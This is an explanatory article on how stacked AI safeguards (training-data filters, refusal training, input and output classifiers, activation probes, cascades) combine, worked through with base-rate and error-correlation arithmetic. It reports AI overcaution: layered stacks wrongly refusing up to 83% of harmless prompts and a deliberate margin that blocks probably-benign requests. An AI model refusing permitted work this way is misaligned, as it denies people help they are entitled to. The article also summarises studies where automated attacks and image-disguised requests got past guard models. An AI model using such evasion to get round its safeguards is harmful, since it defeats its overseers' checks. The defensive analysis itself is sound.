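# Stacked filters and corrections in AI systems: how they change error and bias

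## What layers surround an AI model, and how are their errors counted?

The developer of a commercial AI system filters the data from which the model learns, trains the model to decline certain requests, and runs smaller programs that screen what users send and what the model writes back. A layer is any such step, before, around or after the model, that changes which outputs reach the user. Developers stack layers because none works well enough alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, but attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

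Layers also make errors. A filter that blocks dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones, which hurts the people who made them. It is therefore hard to tell whether a layer improves a system until someone has counted each kind of error separately. The answer also depends to a surprising degree on how rare the layer's target is.

### Where a layer can act

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how chemists developed a blood-pressure drug from snake venom. The question is harmless, but it is similar to some harmful ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses this drug, captopril, as an example in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) to explain why useful and dangerous biology are so hard to tell apart. The chemists had to isolate the toxic components that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

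The first layer, a training-data filter, acted long before the student typed anything. Such a filter removes documents from the text the developer uses to train the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's flagship models, describes a data pipeline that filters partly to reduce personal information. A developer who removed every document about toxins would produce a model with little information about captopril.

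The next layer is safety training, in which the developer trains the model itself to answer some requests and decline others, without a separate program. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. The model can therefore treat the same question differently depending on the account.

When the student presses enter, the product places a system prompt before the question. The system prompt contains standing instructions from whoever built the product, such as to discuss medicines but give no laboratory protocols. In a guide for developers, Google warns that a model can still produce harmful text even with safety tuning and a well-designed prompt, and recommends adding classifiers. An input classifier scores the question before the model answers it, and an output classifier scores the answer.

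Astra also has a layer in between. For higher-risk uses, small classifiers called probes read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check looks at it, then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. A two-tier monitor also scans every conversation. A fast classifier checks only whether the topic falls in one of the areas of concern. If it does, a slower reasoning model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. The fast classifier would quite likely flag the venom question, and the slower model should let it through.

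Some layers change numbers instead of text. A classifier's scores may be too high for all writers or only for one kind, and post-processing rescales the scores or shifts the decisions without retraining the classifier. The last layer is review by people. OpenAI, for example, sends accounts that reach a set risk level to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to manual review.

### What follows a flag

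A flag means only that a score has crossed a threshold. The product's response is a separate choice, and it determines how much a mistaken flag harms the user.

The bluntest response is to block the item, usually with a canned reply. The system can instead escalate it to a stronger model or a person, as Astra's two-tier monitor does. It can also rewrite the request. indepth.dev's *Building Model Armor* describes a design in which one step strips embedded system-prompt tags from the user's text and puts a safety notice in front of what remains. A classifier can also abstain, giving no verdict on an uncertain item and leaving it to a human reviewer. Or the system can fall back to a less capable model, as Anthropic's Fable 5 does when it hands a flagged biology question to Opus 5. A student who asks about captopril loses rather little if a weaker model answers, but a student who gets only an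 apology has received a false refusal, meaning that a legitimate request went unanswered.

### Counting the errors

A filter can make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags. The miss rate is the share of items deserving a flag that it lets through, and recall is the share it catches, so a filter with 90% recall has a miss rate of 10%. Each of these rates is calculated within one kind of item, so none of them depends on how many items of each kind there are. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag. Because flagged items can be of either kind, precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that deserve a flag.

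If a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, one filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 harmful requests and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999. Its precision is about 0.9%, because only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct.

Most filters produce a score and flag an item when the score reaches a threshold. Moving the threshold changes which mistakes the filter makes, but not how well it can tell harmful items from harmless ones. In the table below, the middle row shows the filter just described, and the other two rows show invented but plausible figures for the same filter at a lower and a higher threshold.

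| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 3% | 5 | 29,997 | 0.3% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Higher | 70% | 0.1% | 30 | about 1,000 | 6.5% |

Going from the middle row to the lower threshold prevents five misses but adds about 20,000 false flags. Some developers accept this kind of trade-off on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to fire on requests it knows are probably benign, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

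SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found a similar trade-off across two whole products. According to figures OpenAI published, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, compared with 99%. The miss rate roughly halved, while wrongful refusals rose from 1% to 4.7%. The two models differ in much more than a threshold, so the change isn't simply a move along one trade-off curve, but it follows the usual pattern of fewer misses and more wrongful refusals.

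Calibration is different from accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so about 80% of the items it rates as 80% likely to be harmful are harmful. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. All six were overconfident. Hu then divided each model's log-odds by a single fitted constant, a standard fix called temperature scaling. This shrank the calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6 but changed no decisions, because dividing by a positive constant keeps the items in the same order and each score on the same side of 50%. This layer therefore corrects the scores but leaves every false flag in place unless someone also moves the threshold.

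Whether abstention helps depends on that order. Hu set aside the half of the items each model was least confident about, as if for a human reviewer, and measured the error on the rest. Gemma-2-9B's error fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo-2-7B also improved but still got 24.7% of its most confident half wrong, so its confidence would be a poor guide to which items a reviewer can safely skip.

### Why most flags are false when the target is rare

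The filter's precision is only 0.9%, even though 90% recall with 1% false positives is respectable, because there are 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one. In a million requests, the filter catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones but also wrongly flags 9,999 harmless ones, about 111 for each harmful request it catches.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. With π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate,

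precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Before the filter runs, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by R/F, which is 90 here, giving odds of 1 to 111. For half of the flags to be correct at this base rate and recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless requests.

The same error rates can give quite different precision in another setting. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence with these two rates where 1% of interactions are attacks, and its precision is 47.6%. If only 0.1% are attacks, the defence needs a tenth of the false-positive rate to reach a similar precision, 47.4%. As long as the target is rare, a tenfold fall in the base rate lowers precision by about as much as a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate raises it.

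Test sets tend to hide all this, because their builders fill them with examples of what they want to detect. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as mail clients and are following instructions an attacker planted. In the test sets that held both anomalous and normal samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues built has an AUROC of 0.879, which is the chance that it scores a random attack above a random non-attack. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the measure compares one item of each kind, it doesn't take the base rate into account. On their own test set, where about half the samples were attacks, the detector's precision, or the share of its flags that were right, was about four in five.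 At a 2% attack rate its precision would be 7.6%, with 12.2 false alerts for each true one, and at 0.1% it would be 0.4%.

The false-positive rate also varies with the traffic, although it appears as a constant in the formula. That detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision ranges from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the mix of these sessions.

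A commercial product comes close to the worked example. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a text-safety service for platforms with young users. The software company ImproveIT Solutions funded the study. On synthetic English messages, the service had 88.6% recall and a 1.3% false-positive rate. False alarms were worst in the social engineering category, where 95.7% of flags were correct on the balanced test set. If only one message in a hundred were harmful, that share could be as low as 8.3%, at the pessimistic end of the margin of error.

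The effect also occurs outside chatbots. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives an example from training-data filtering, in which a classifier searches 100 billion web documents for 10,000 in a rare language. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it collects 9,900 of the right documents and 10 million wrong ones. Doctors have long known this problem from screening for rare diseases, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same logic to "high-risk" flags for violence.

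The example filter is still useful. It reduces a million requests to 10,089 and keeps 90 of the 100 harmful ones, so a second check that looks only at flagged requests starts from a base rate of harmful requests about 90 times higher. But a single flag from this filter is nearly worthless as grounds for closing someone's account.

Total error is a bad way to judge this filter because misses and false flags do different amounts of harm. The filter makes 10,009 mistakes, about a hundred times as many as the 100 harmful requests that would get through without it. It prevents 90 misses and causes 9,999 false flags, so it is worth using only if a miss does at least 111 times as much harm as a false flag. That is easy to believe when the request is for help building a weapon, but not when it is mildly rude.

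### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is error that tends in one direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards institute NIST, contrasts this systematic distortion with random error, which can mislead in any one case but balances out on average. A filter is biased in this sense if its errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses. Hu's moderators include extreme cases of both. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of benign items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Such bias can be deliberate, as it is in Anthropic's safety margin.

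Bias can also mean a group disparity, which is a difference in error rates between groups. NIST cautions that the statistical sense does not cover every risk that bias in AI poses. The service that Tuzhykov tested showed both kinds of bias. It leaned towards misses, letting through about one harmful English message in nine and flagging roughly one harmless message in 77. It also served some speakers much worse than others. Across all languages, recall was 95.1% on messages from perpetrators, 89.9% on messages from victims describing something still going on, and 63.6% on reports by third parties. Tuzhykov sent the third-party reports without the settings that the service offers for them, so the gap may be smaller when those settings are used.

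A layer can reduce total error while changing both kinds of bias. One of Hu's reference models is a version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained to reason before it answers. The extra training cut the share of wrong decisions from 46% to 19% and the false alarm rate from 85% to 17%, but it raised the miss rate from 8% to 21%. A developer who cared mainly about misses would have been better off with the original model, despite its false alarms.

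A change that reduces total false flags can also widen the disparity between groups. Suppose that a tenth of the harmless requests in the running example come from people writing in a second language, and that the filter at first flags 1% of harmless requests from everybody. The developer then retunes it, and the rate drops to 0.5% for native writers and rises to 2% for second-language writers. Total false flags fall from 9,999 to about 6,500, but those affecting second-language writers rise from about 1,000 to about 2,000.

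## What happens to the error rates when filters are combined?

A developer who adds a second filter to the one in the running example has to decide what to do when the two disagree. The system can flag a request if either filter flags it, or only if both do. It can also average the filters' scores and apply one threshold to the average.

The first two rules have simple formulas if the filters err independently. This means that, among harmful requests, a miss by one filter doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and likewise for false flags among harmless requests. The arithmetic below assumes independence, which is sometimes about right and sometimes badly wrong. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that a rule-based filter and a language-model judge together missed 1.3% of dangerous agent actions, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their miss rates, but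 that two language-model judges together missed far more than predicted.

### Any filter or all filters

Write R₁ and R₂ for the two filters' recalls and F₁ and F₂ for their false-positive rates. If any flag is enough,

recall = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) and false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂).

If both filters must flag,

recall = R₁R₂ and false-positive rate = F₁F₂.

If a request is blocked when any filter flags it, a harmful request gets through only if every filter misses it. The miss rates therefore multiply, and the combined rate falls quickly as filters are added, but each filter also adds its own false positives. If a request is blocked only when all the filters flag it, the false-positive rates multiply instead, and each filter adds its own misses.

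Suppose both filters have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and the system again receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful.

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Any of two | 1 | about 19,900 | 0.5% |
| All of two | 19 | about 100 | 45% |

The "any" and "all" rules differ only on requests that exactly one filter flags. There are about 19,800 of these, and 18 of them are harmful, or one in 1,100. The rate is this low because the lack of a second flag almost cancels the evidence from the first. So "any" is the better rule only if a miss does at least 1,100 times as much harm as a false flag. "All" is better than no filter once a miss does about 1.2 times as much harm as a false flag, while a single filter is better than none only once a miss does 111 times as much. A developer can also,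 for example, block the requests that both filters flag and use a weaker model to answer those that only one flags.

When the target is rare, the "any" rule can quickly add many false positives. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a money-laundering benchmark, pairs a conventional classifier with a language model on a reduced test set, where one sampled legitimate transaction can stand for about 470 in the full data. One extra false positive from the language model can therefore count as about 470 under "any". The "all" rule avoids most of these false positives, but it can't recover a laundering transaction that the conventional classifier missed.

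Real filters often make more errors than the one in the example. Hu also tested four guard models, which are language models trained to check content against a policy. Their average false-positive rates ranged from 3.8% to 18.7%, and their miss rates from 10.9% to 50.2%. If their errors were independent, flagging whatever any of the four flagged would miss only 0.3% of harmful items but flag 35% of harmless ones. Flagging only what both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard flagged would reduce false flags to 0.6% but miss 42% of harmful items.

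Adding a weak filter to a strong one can increase the total number of errors. *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, by Daugman, gives an example from identity checks. A strong test wrongly accepts one impostor in 1,000 and wrongly rejects one genuine person in 1,000, and a weak test makes each error ten times as often. With 100,000 people of each kind, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. If the system accepts anyone who passes either test, it makes 1,100, because the weak test correctly accepts 99 genuine people whom the strong test rejected but also accepts 999 more impostors. Requiring people to pass both tests also produces 1,100 errors, mostly wrongful rejections. Daugman's remedy is to move the weak test's threshold before combining the two. Under the "either" rule, the weak test can correct at most the strong test's 100 wrongful rejections, so it can lower the total only if it accepts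 fewer than 100 additional impostors.

### Averaging the scores

A yes-or-no verdict throws away how confident the filter was. If two filters both score a request just below their thresholds, it may well be more suspicious than one that the first filter scores just above its threshold and the second considers plainly harmless. Yet "any" flags only the less suspicious request, and "all" flags neither. An average can get this right. With scores s₁ and s₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and a single threshold t, the system flags a request if

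w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ ≥ t.

How well this rule performs depends on how the scores are spread, so it can't be worked out from recall and false-positive rates alone. Suppose each filter's scores form a bell curve for harmless requests and another of the same width for harmful ones, far enough apart to give the usual 90% recall at 1% false positives. Suppose also that the developer retunes every rule to catch exactly 90 of the 100 harmful requests. A single filter then flags 9,999 harmless requests, "any" about 1,750, "all" about 580, and the equal-weight average about 70. All three rules beat the single filter here because the developer has adjusted the thresholds for each rule, whereas the earlier table kept them fixed.

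In this idealised case no other rule could do better than the average. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out. The lemma shows that the best recall for a given false-positive rate comes from a single threshold on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a given result is among harmful items than among harmless ones. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) applies the same result to pairs of medical markers and credits it to McIntosh and Pepe (2002). If two filters err independently, the likelihood ratio for both scores together is the product of the two separate ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Adding scores therefore works well when each score behaves like the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It works less well when one filter is overconfident,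 as all six of Hu's general-purpose moderators were, because its inflated scores will dominate the average unless the developer rescales them or gives them less weight.

Some evidence suggests that averaging also works on real data. A NIST review of methods for combining biometric tests cites a 1998 experiment by Kittler and colleagues with face and voice data from 37 people. Adding the classifiers' estimated probabilities beat taking the highest, the lowest, the median, the product or a majority vote. If the filters share a threshold, applying it to the highest score is the same as the "any" rule, and applying it to the lowest is the same as the "all" rule. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a current safeguard, an Anthropic cascade that gives a probe's score a weight of 0.55 and a separate classifier's score a weight of 0.45.

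### Sharing a false-positive budget

Product teams often have a limit on how many harmless requests they are willing to flag in total. Under "any", every filter uses up part of that limit. Five independent filters with a 1% false-positive rate each would flag 4.9% of harmless requests, or about 49,000 in the running example. To keep the total at a, each of k filters can have a false-positive rate of at most

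1 − (1 − a)^(1/k).

For five filters and a 1% total, that is about 0.2% each. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives this formula, the Šidák correction, for detectors running in parallel, and notes that it relies on independence. Without independence, the safe share is a/k, the Bonferroni correction. For five filters, the Bonferroni share is only slightly stricter, at 0.2% instead of 0.2008%.

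Statisticians developed such corrections for studies that test many hypotheses at once. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), a paper on running many product experiments, argues that limiting the chance of even one false positive makes sense when each one does specific harm, rather than when the harm is diluted among many useful discoveries. Wrongly blocking a user is closer to the first case.

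The smaller share lowers each filter's recall. With the bell-curve scores above, cutting a filter's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.2% reduces its recall from 90% to about 77%. Five such filters together would still catch 99.9% of harmful requests if they erred independently. If they all erred on the same requests, they would catch only 77%, less than the 90% that one filter would catch using the whole budget. Their combined false-positive rate would then be only 0.2%, a fifth of the budget, so a developer who had measured the overlap could loosen the thresholds again.

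A budget also holds only for traffic similar to what the developer used to set it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven layers around an open model, Vicuna-7B. They set each layer that had an adjustable threshold to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. They then tried 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. Counting the model's own refusals, 8% to 39% of these prompts went unanswered with one layer at a time. With all seven layers, 83% went unanswered, compared with the 81% expected if the layers' errors were independent.

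The formula's apparent success is partly luck. When tested separately, the layers tended to refuse the same prompts, and between them they refused only 60 of the 100. The assembled stack also refused 23 prompts that no layer had refused alone. Two of the layers change the prompt or its context, which can lead to refusals that neither causes by itself.

### Cascades

Under "all", running every filter on every request is wasteful, because once one filter passes a request, the others can't change the result. A cascade avoids this by first running a filter that needs little compute, then sending only the requests it flags to one that needs more. In the running example, the second filter processes 10,089 requests instead of a million, and the final verdicts are the same as if both filters had checked every request. If the second filter needs 100 times as much compute as the first, the average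 compute per request falls from 101 units to about 2.

The best-known early example is the face detector in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001). It slides a small window over each image at many positions and sizes. Almost none of these windows contains a face, so the detector has to reject most of them with little computation. Its first stage checks just two simple patterns of light and dark, and Viola and Jones could set its threshold to keep every face in a validation set while discarding 60% of the windows without faces.

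*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004) works through the arithmetic for a cascade of filters. If ten stages each keep 99% of the faces and 30% of the non-faces that reach them, the cascade keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of faces and 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%, of non-faces. A 30% false-positive rate would be far too high for a single filter, but it is low enough for each stage of this cascade. The 99% detection rate is the more demanding requirement, because no later stage can recover a face that an earlier one has discarded.

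The finished detector had 38 stages and over 6,000 features, but on a difficult test set it evaluated an average of only about ten features per window. Viola and Jones also compared a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature stages. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was almost ten times faster.

Some cascades follow the "all" rule only loosely. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with two thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to classify. Because the probe can flag a request by itself, this design can catch attacks that the language model would have missed, which a strict "all" cascade cannot do. It used the language model on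 less than 10% of requests and still had a lower miss rate than the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

### Measuring and tuning the stages together

The face-detector calculation uses each stage's rates on the inputs that reach that stage. Multiplying rates measured this way gives the right answer even if the stages' errors are correlated. If a developer instead measures each stage on ordinary traffic, the product is right only if the stages' errors are independent.

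The difference can be large, since the first stage has already removed the easy cases. In the running example, the second filter flags 1% of ordinary harmless requests. Suppose it flags 20% of the 9,999 harmless requests that the first filter wrongly flagged, because they mention toxins or explosives and are hard for any filter. About 2,000 false flags then remain instead of 100, and even if the cascade still catches 81 harmful requests, precision falls from 45% to 4%. Viola and Jones noticed the same effect. They trained their later stages on the earlier stages' mistakes, and because these examples were harder, the later stages had higher false-positive rates at a given detection rate.

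The thresholds also depend on each other. For 90% recall overall, the two stages' recalls have to multiply to 90%, and many pairs do. The table again assumes the bell-curve scores and independent errors.

| First-stage recall | Second-stage recall | Harmless requests sent to second stage | Harmless requests flagged at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | about 100,000 | about 1,150 |
| 95% | 95% | about 24,000 | about 580 |
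| 91% | 99% | about 11,500 | about 1,150 |

The even split gives the fewest false flags, but the strict first stage in the bottom row halves the second stage's work. A developer who tuned only the first stage could not choose between these two splits. A much stronger second stage would change which split is best.

*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) adjusts all the thresholds in a cascade at once, minimising errors plus a penalty for computing cost. He, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CascadeFilter*, also tune thresholds together, for a system that searches documents. A small model first reads extracts from a document, then the whole document if it is unsure, and a large model takes over if the small one is still unsure. They count an error whenever the final answer differs from the large model's. Requiring more confidence after the small model reads the whole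 document can only reduce errors by this measure, because more documents go to the large model. Requiring more confidence after it reads the extracts can increase them, because the small model may get a document right from the extracts and then wrong from the full text. He and colleagues test pairs of thresholds on a sample that the large model has labelled, and choose the cheapest pair that keeps the whole cascade within the error limit.

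## Do different safeguards fail on the same inputs?

Filters' errors are often correlated. A harmful request in mild wording may be hard for any filter to recognise, so a second filter will tend to miss what the first missed.

The error correlation, r, measures this overlap. It is 0 if the filters err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same requests. For filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of harmful requests that both miss is

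p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, both miss the same request 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises that to 5.5%. The second filter is still useful, but it catches only 45% of the harmful requests that the first one misses, compared with 90% of harmful requests overall.

The same formula gives the share of harmless requests that both filters flag if we replace miss rates with false-positive rates and measure r on harmless requests. If both false-positive rates are 1%, a correlation of 0.5 raises that share from 0.01% to about 0.5%. The table applies both results to the running example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful.

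| Rule | Correlation | Harmful requests missed, on average | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of two | 0 | 1 | about 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Any of two | 0.5 | 5.5 | about 14,950 | 0.6% |
| All of two | 0 | 19 | about 100 | 45% |
| All of two | 0.5 | 14.5 | about 5,050 | 1.7% |

Correlated errors make both rules behave more like a single filter. They do the most harm to the "all" rule, whose false positives rise fiftyfold, although it also misses fewer harmful requests. The "any" rule flags about 5,000 fewer harmless requests because the filters now make many of their mistakes on the same ones.

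A low correlation between two filters' misses doesn't prove that they miss different requests. If one filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the other misses 1%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.3, even if the weaker filter misses everything that the stronger one misses.

### Programs written independently

Engineers met the same problem in N-version programming, which aims to make software more reliable by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and using the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random test cases and compared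 the outputs with a trusted reference version's.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

Copying is unlikely to explain the shared failures, because the students were told not to discuss the project and programs from different universities failed on the same tests. Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for any programmer.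 They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests.

Eckhardt and Lee turned this idea into a model, which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* sets out. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

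E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of their average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. In that case, even teams working in isolation will produce programs that fail together more often than independence predicts.

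The same reasoning applies to filters. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are easy and each filter misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each filter misses 55% of them. Each filter then misses 10% overall. If two filters err independently within each group, 3.25% of harmful requests will get past both, more than three times the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25, although neither filter influences the other.

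Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reviewed this work and concluded that separately written versions cannot be assumed to fail independently. Using them does increase reliability, but it is hard to establish by how much for a particular system. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find mistakes in the requirements.

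Making safeguards deliberately different can prevent more joint failures than developing them in isolation. If two methods find different inputs hard, a covariance replaces the variance in the formula. The covariance can be negative, which would make joint failures rarer than independence predicts. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues extended this kind of model to bug-finding methods in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. How well a combination works depends on how effective each method is and on the dependence between them. Likewise, a developer choosing a second filter might do better with a mediocre one that works differently from the first than with a good one that resembles it.

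### Errors that language models share

Many filters are language models, so it matters whether different language models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

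Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more, and that more accurate models shared more of their errors even after accounting for the company. A developer who replaces two weak guard models with two strong ones may therefore lower each one's miss rate but make their misses more correlated.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option looked attractive. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one.

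Language models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A pair of safety filters could behave differently from models answering questions, but these results fit Yang's finding that two language-model judges tend to miss the same dangerous actions.

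### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the overlap directly for the seven layers described earlier. Two detect statistically unusual text, two are probes, and one is a guard model. The other two are a system prompt that encourages refusal and an "aggregator", which runs several slightly garbled copies of the request and takes a vote. Alotaibi and Ahmed put the layers around Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7B, then ran an automated search for attacks that would get 100 harmful tasks through.

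Safeguards can "fail together" in three senses. Both layers may be vulnerable to the same harmful tasks, even if the attacker has to word the task differently for each layer. Both layers may also let through the identical prompt, which is the case the correlation formula describes. The third sense is that an attacker gets past the assembled stack, and a developer most wants to know how often this happens.

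None of these quantities determines the others. Two layers can be vulnerable to the same tasks without ever failing on the same prompt, because wording that gets a task past a filter for unusual text may not fool a guard model. The full stack also behaves differently from its layers tested alone, because some layers change the prompt or the way the model answers, so later layers receive inputs that their individual tests didn't include.

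On Vicuna, pairs of layers that excluded the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across tasks. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against the model with no safeguards, the two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of layers had a measurably higher correlation than this, so these figures alone are not strong evidence that the layers share weaknesses.

Much of the shared failure arose because some tasks are much easier than others to get out of the model. Accounting for how often each task succeeded against the bare model removed 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama-2. This variation in difficulty is the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. A joint miss does the same harm whatever its cause, but the role of task difficulty suggests that swapping one of these layers for another would not reduce joint misses much.

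A high correlation between two layers' failures can mean that they share a blind spot, or merely that neither blocks anything. In the results for identical prompts, one text filter and one probe blocked none of 800 attack prompts, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1. Each also had a correlation of 1 with using no safeguard.

The table shows results for the assembled stacks. Each prediction is the number of tasks that got past every layer when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each layer separately.

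| Model and stack | Predicted to get through | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six layers without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Llama-2, six layers without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama-2, all seven layers | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |

Six layers together protected Vicuna better than the best single layer, but they achieved less than half of the predicted improvement. Multiplying the layers' separate attack success rates would have given a far lower prediction, about 14%. The attack succeeded 74% of the time against Vicuna with no added layers, so multiplying would in effect have counted the model's own refusals six times. When the stack included the guard model, it did about as well as the guard model alone.

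The original attack got past the guard model 3% of the time. A different automated attack got past it 19% of the time, although it tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. The stack's 2% failure rate may therefore also be higher against another attacker.

False refusals were also more common than the separate tests suggested. The full stack refused 83% of the harmless counterparts to the harmful tasks, compared with the 60% those tests suggested. On 400 other harmless requests that sound risky, at least one layer refused 90% when the layers were tested separately, but the full stack refused all but two. The six-layer stack looks like a poor trade-off on these figures, since it cut successful attacks on Vicuna from 74% to 57% but raised false refusals on the harmless counterparts from 8% to 82%.

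Both models date from 2023, have about seven billion parameters, and are far weaker than current systems. The study also used a single set of harmful tasks and one-message attacks. The choice of weak models was partly deliberate, because you can measure whether failures are correlated only if the layers sometimes fail. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded so rarely that the correlations between layers were too unstable to interpret. The numbers may not carry over to a commercial product, but the difference between testing the layers separately and testing them together is a good reason to test the assembled product.

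### What a safeguard adds to the model's own refusals

A filter that stops only what the model would have refused anyway adds little. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated refusals by a guard model from refusals by the main model. When the guard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and the main model never receives the request. An evaluator can therefore count those messages as the guard's refusals and attribute the rest to the main model.

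When the guard model WildGuard screened disguised harmful requests to two open models, it produced 41% to 45% of the refusals if it saw the requests as an attacker would send them. It produced none when the requests arrived as images, because it reads only text. Its share rose to 99% when the evaluator gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which a deployed filter would not have. A table of total refusals alone would not show how many came from the guard.

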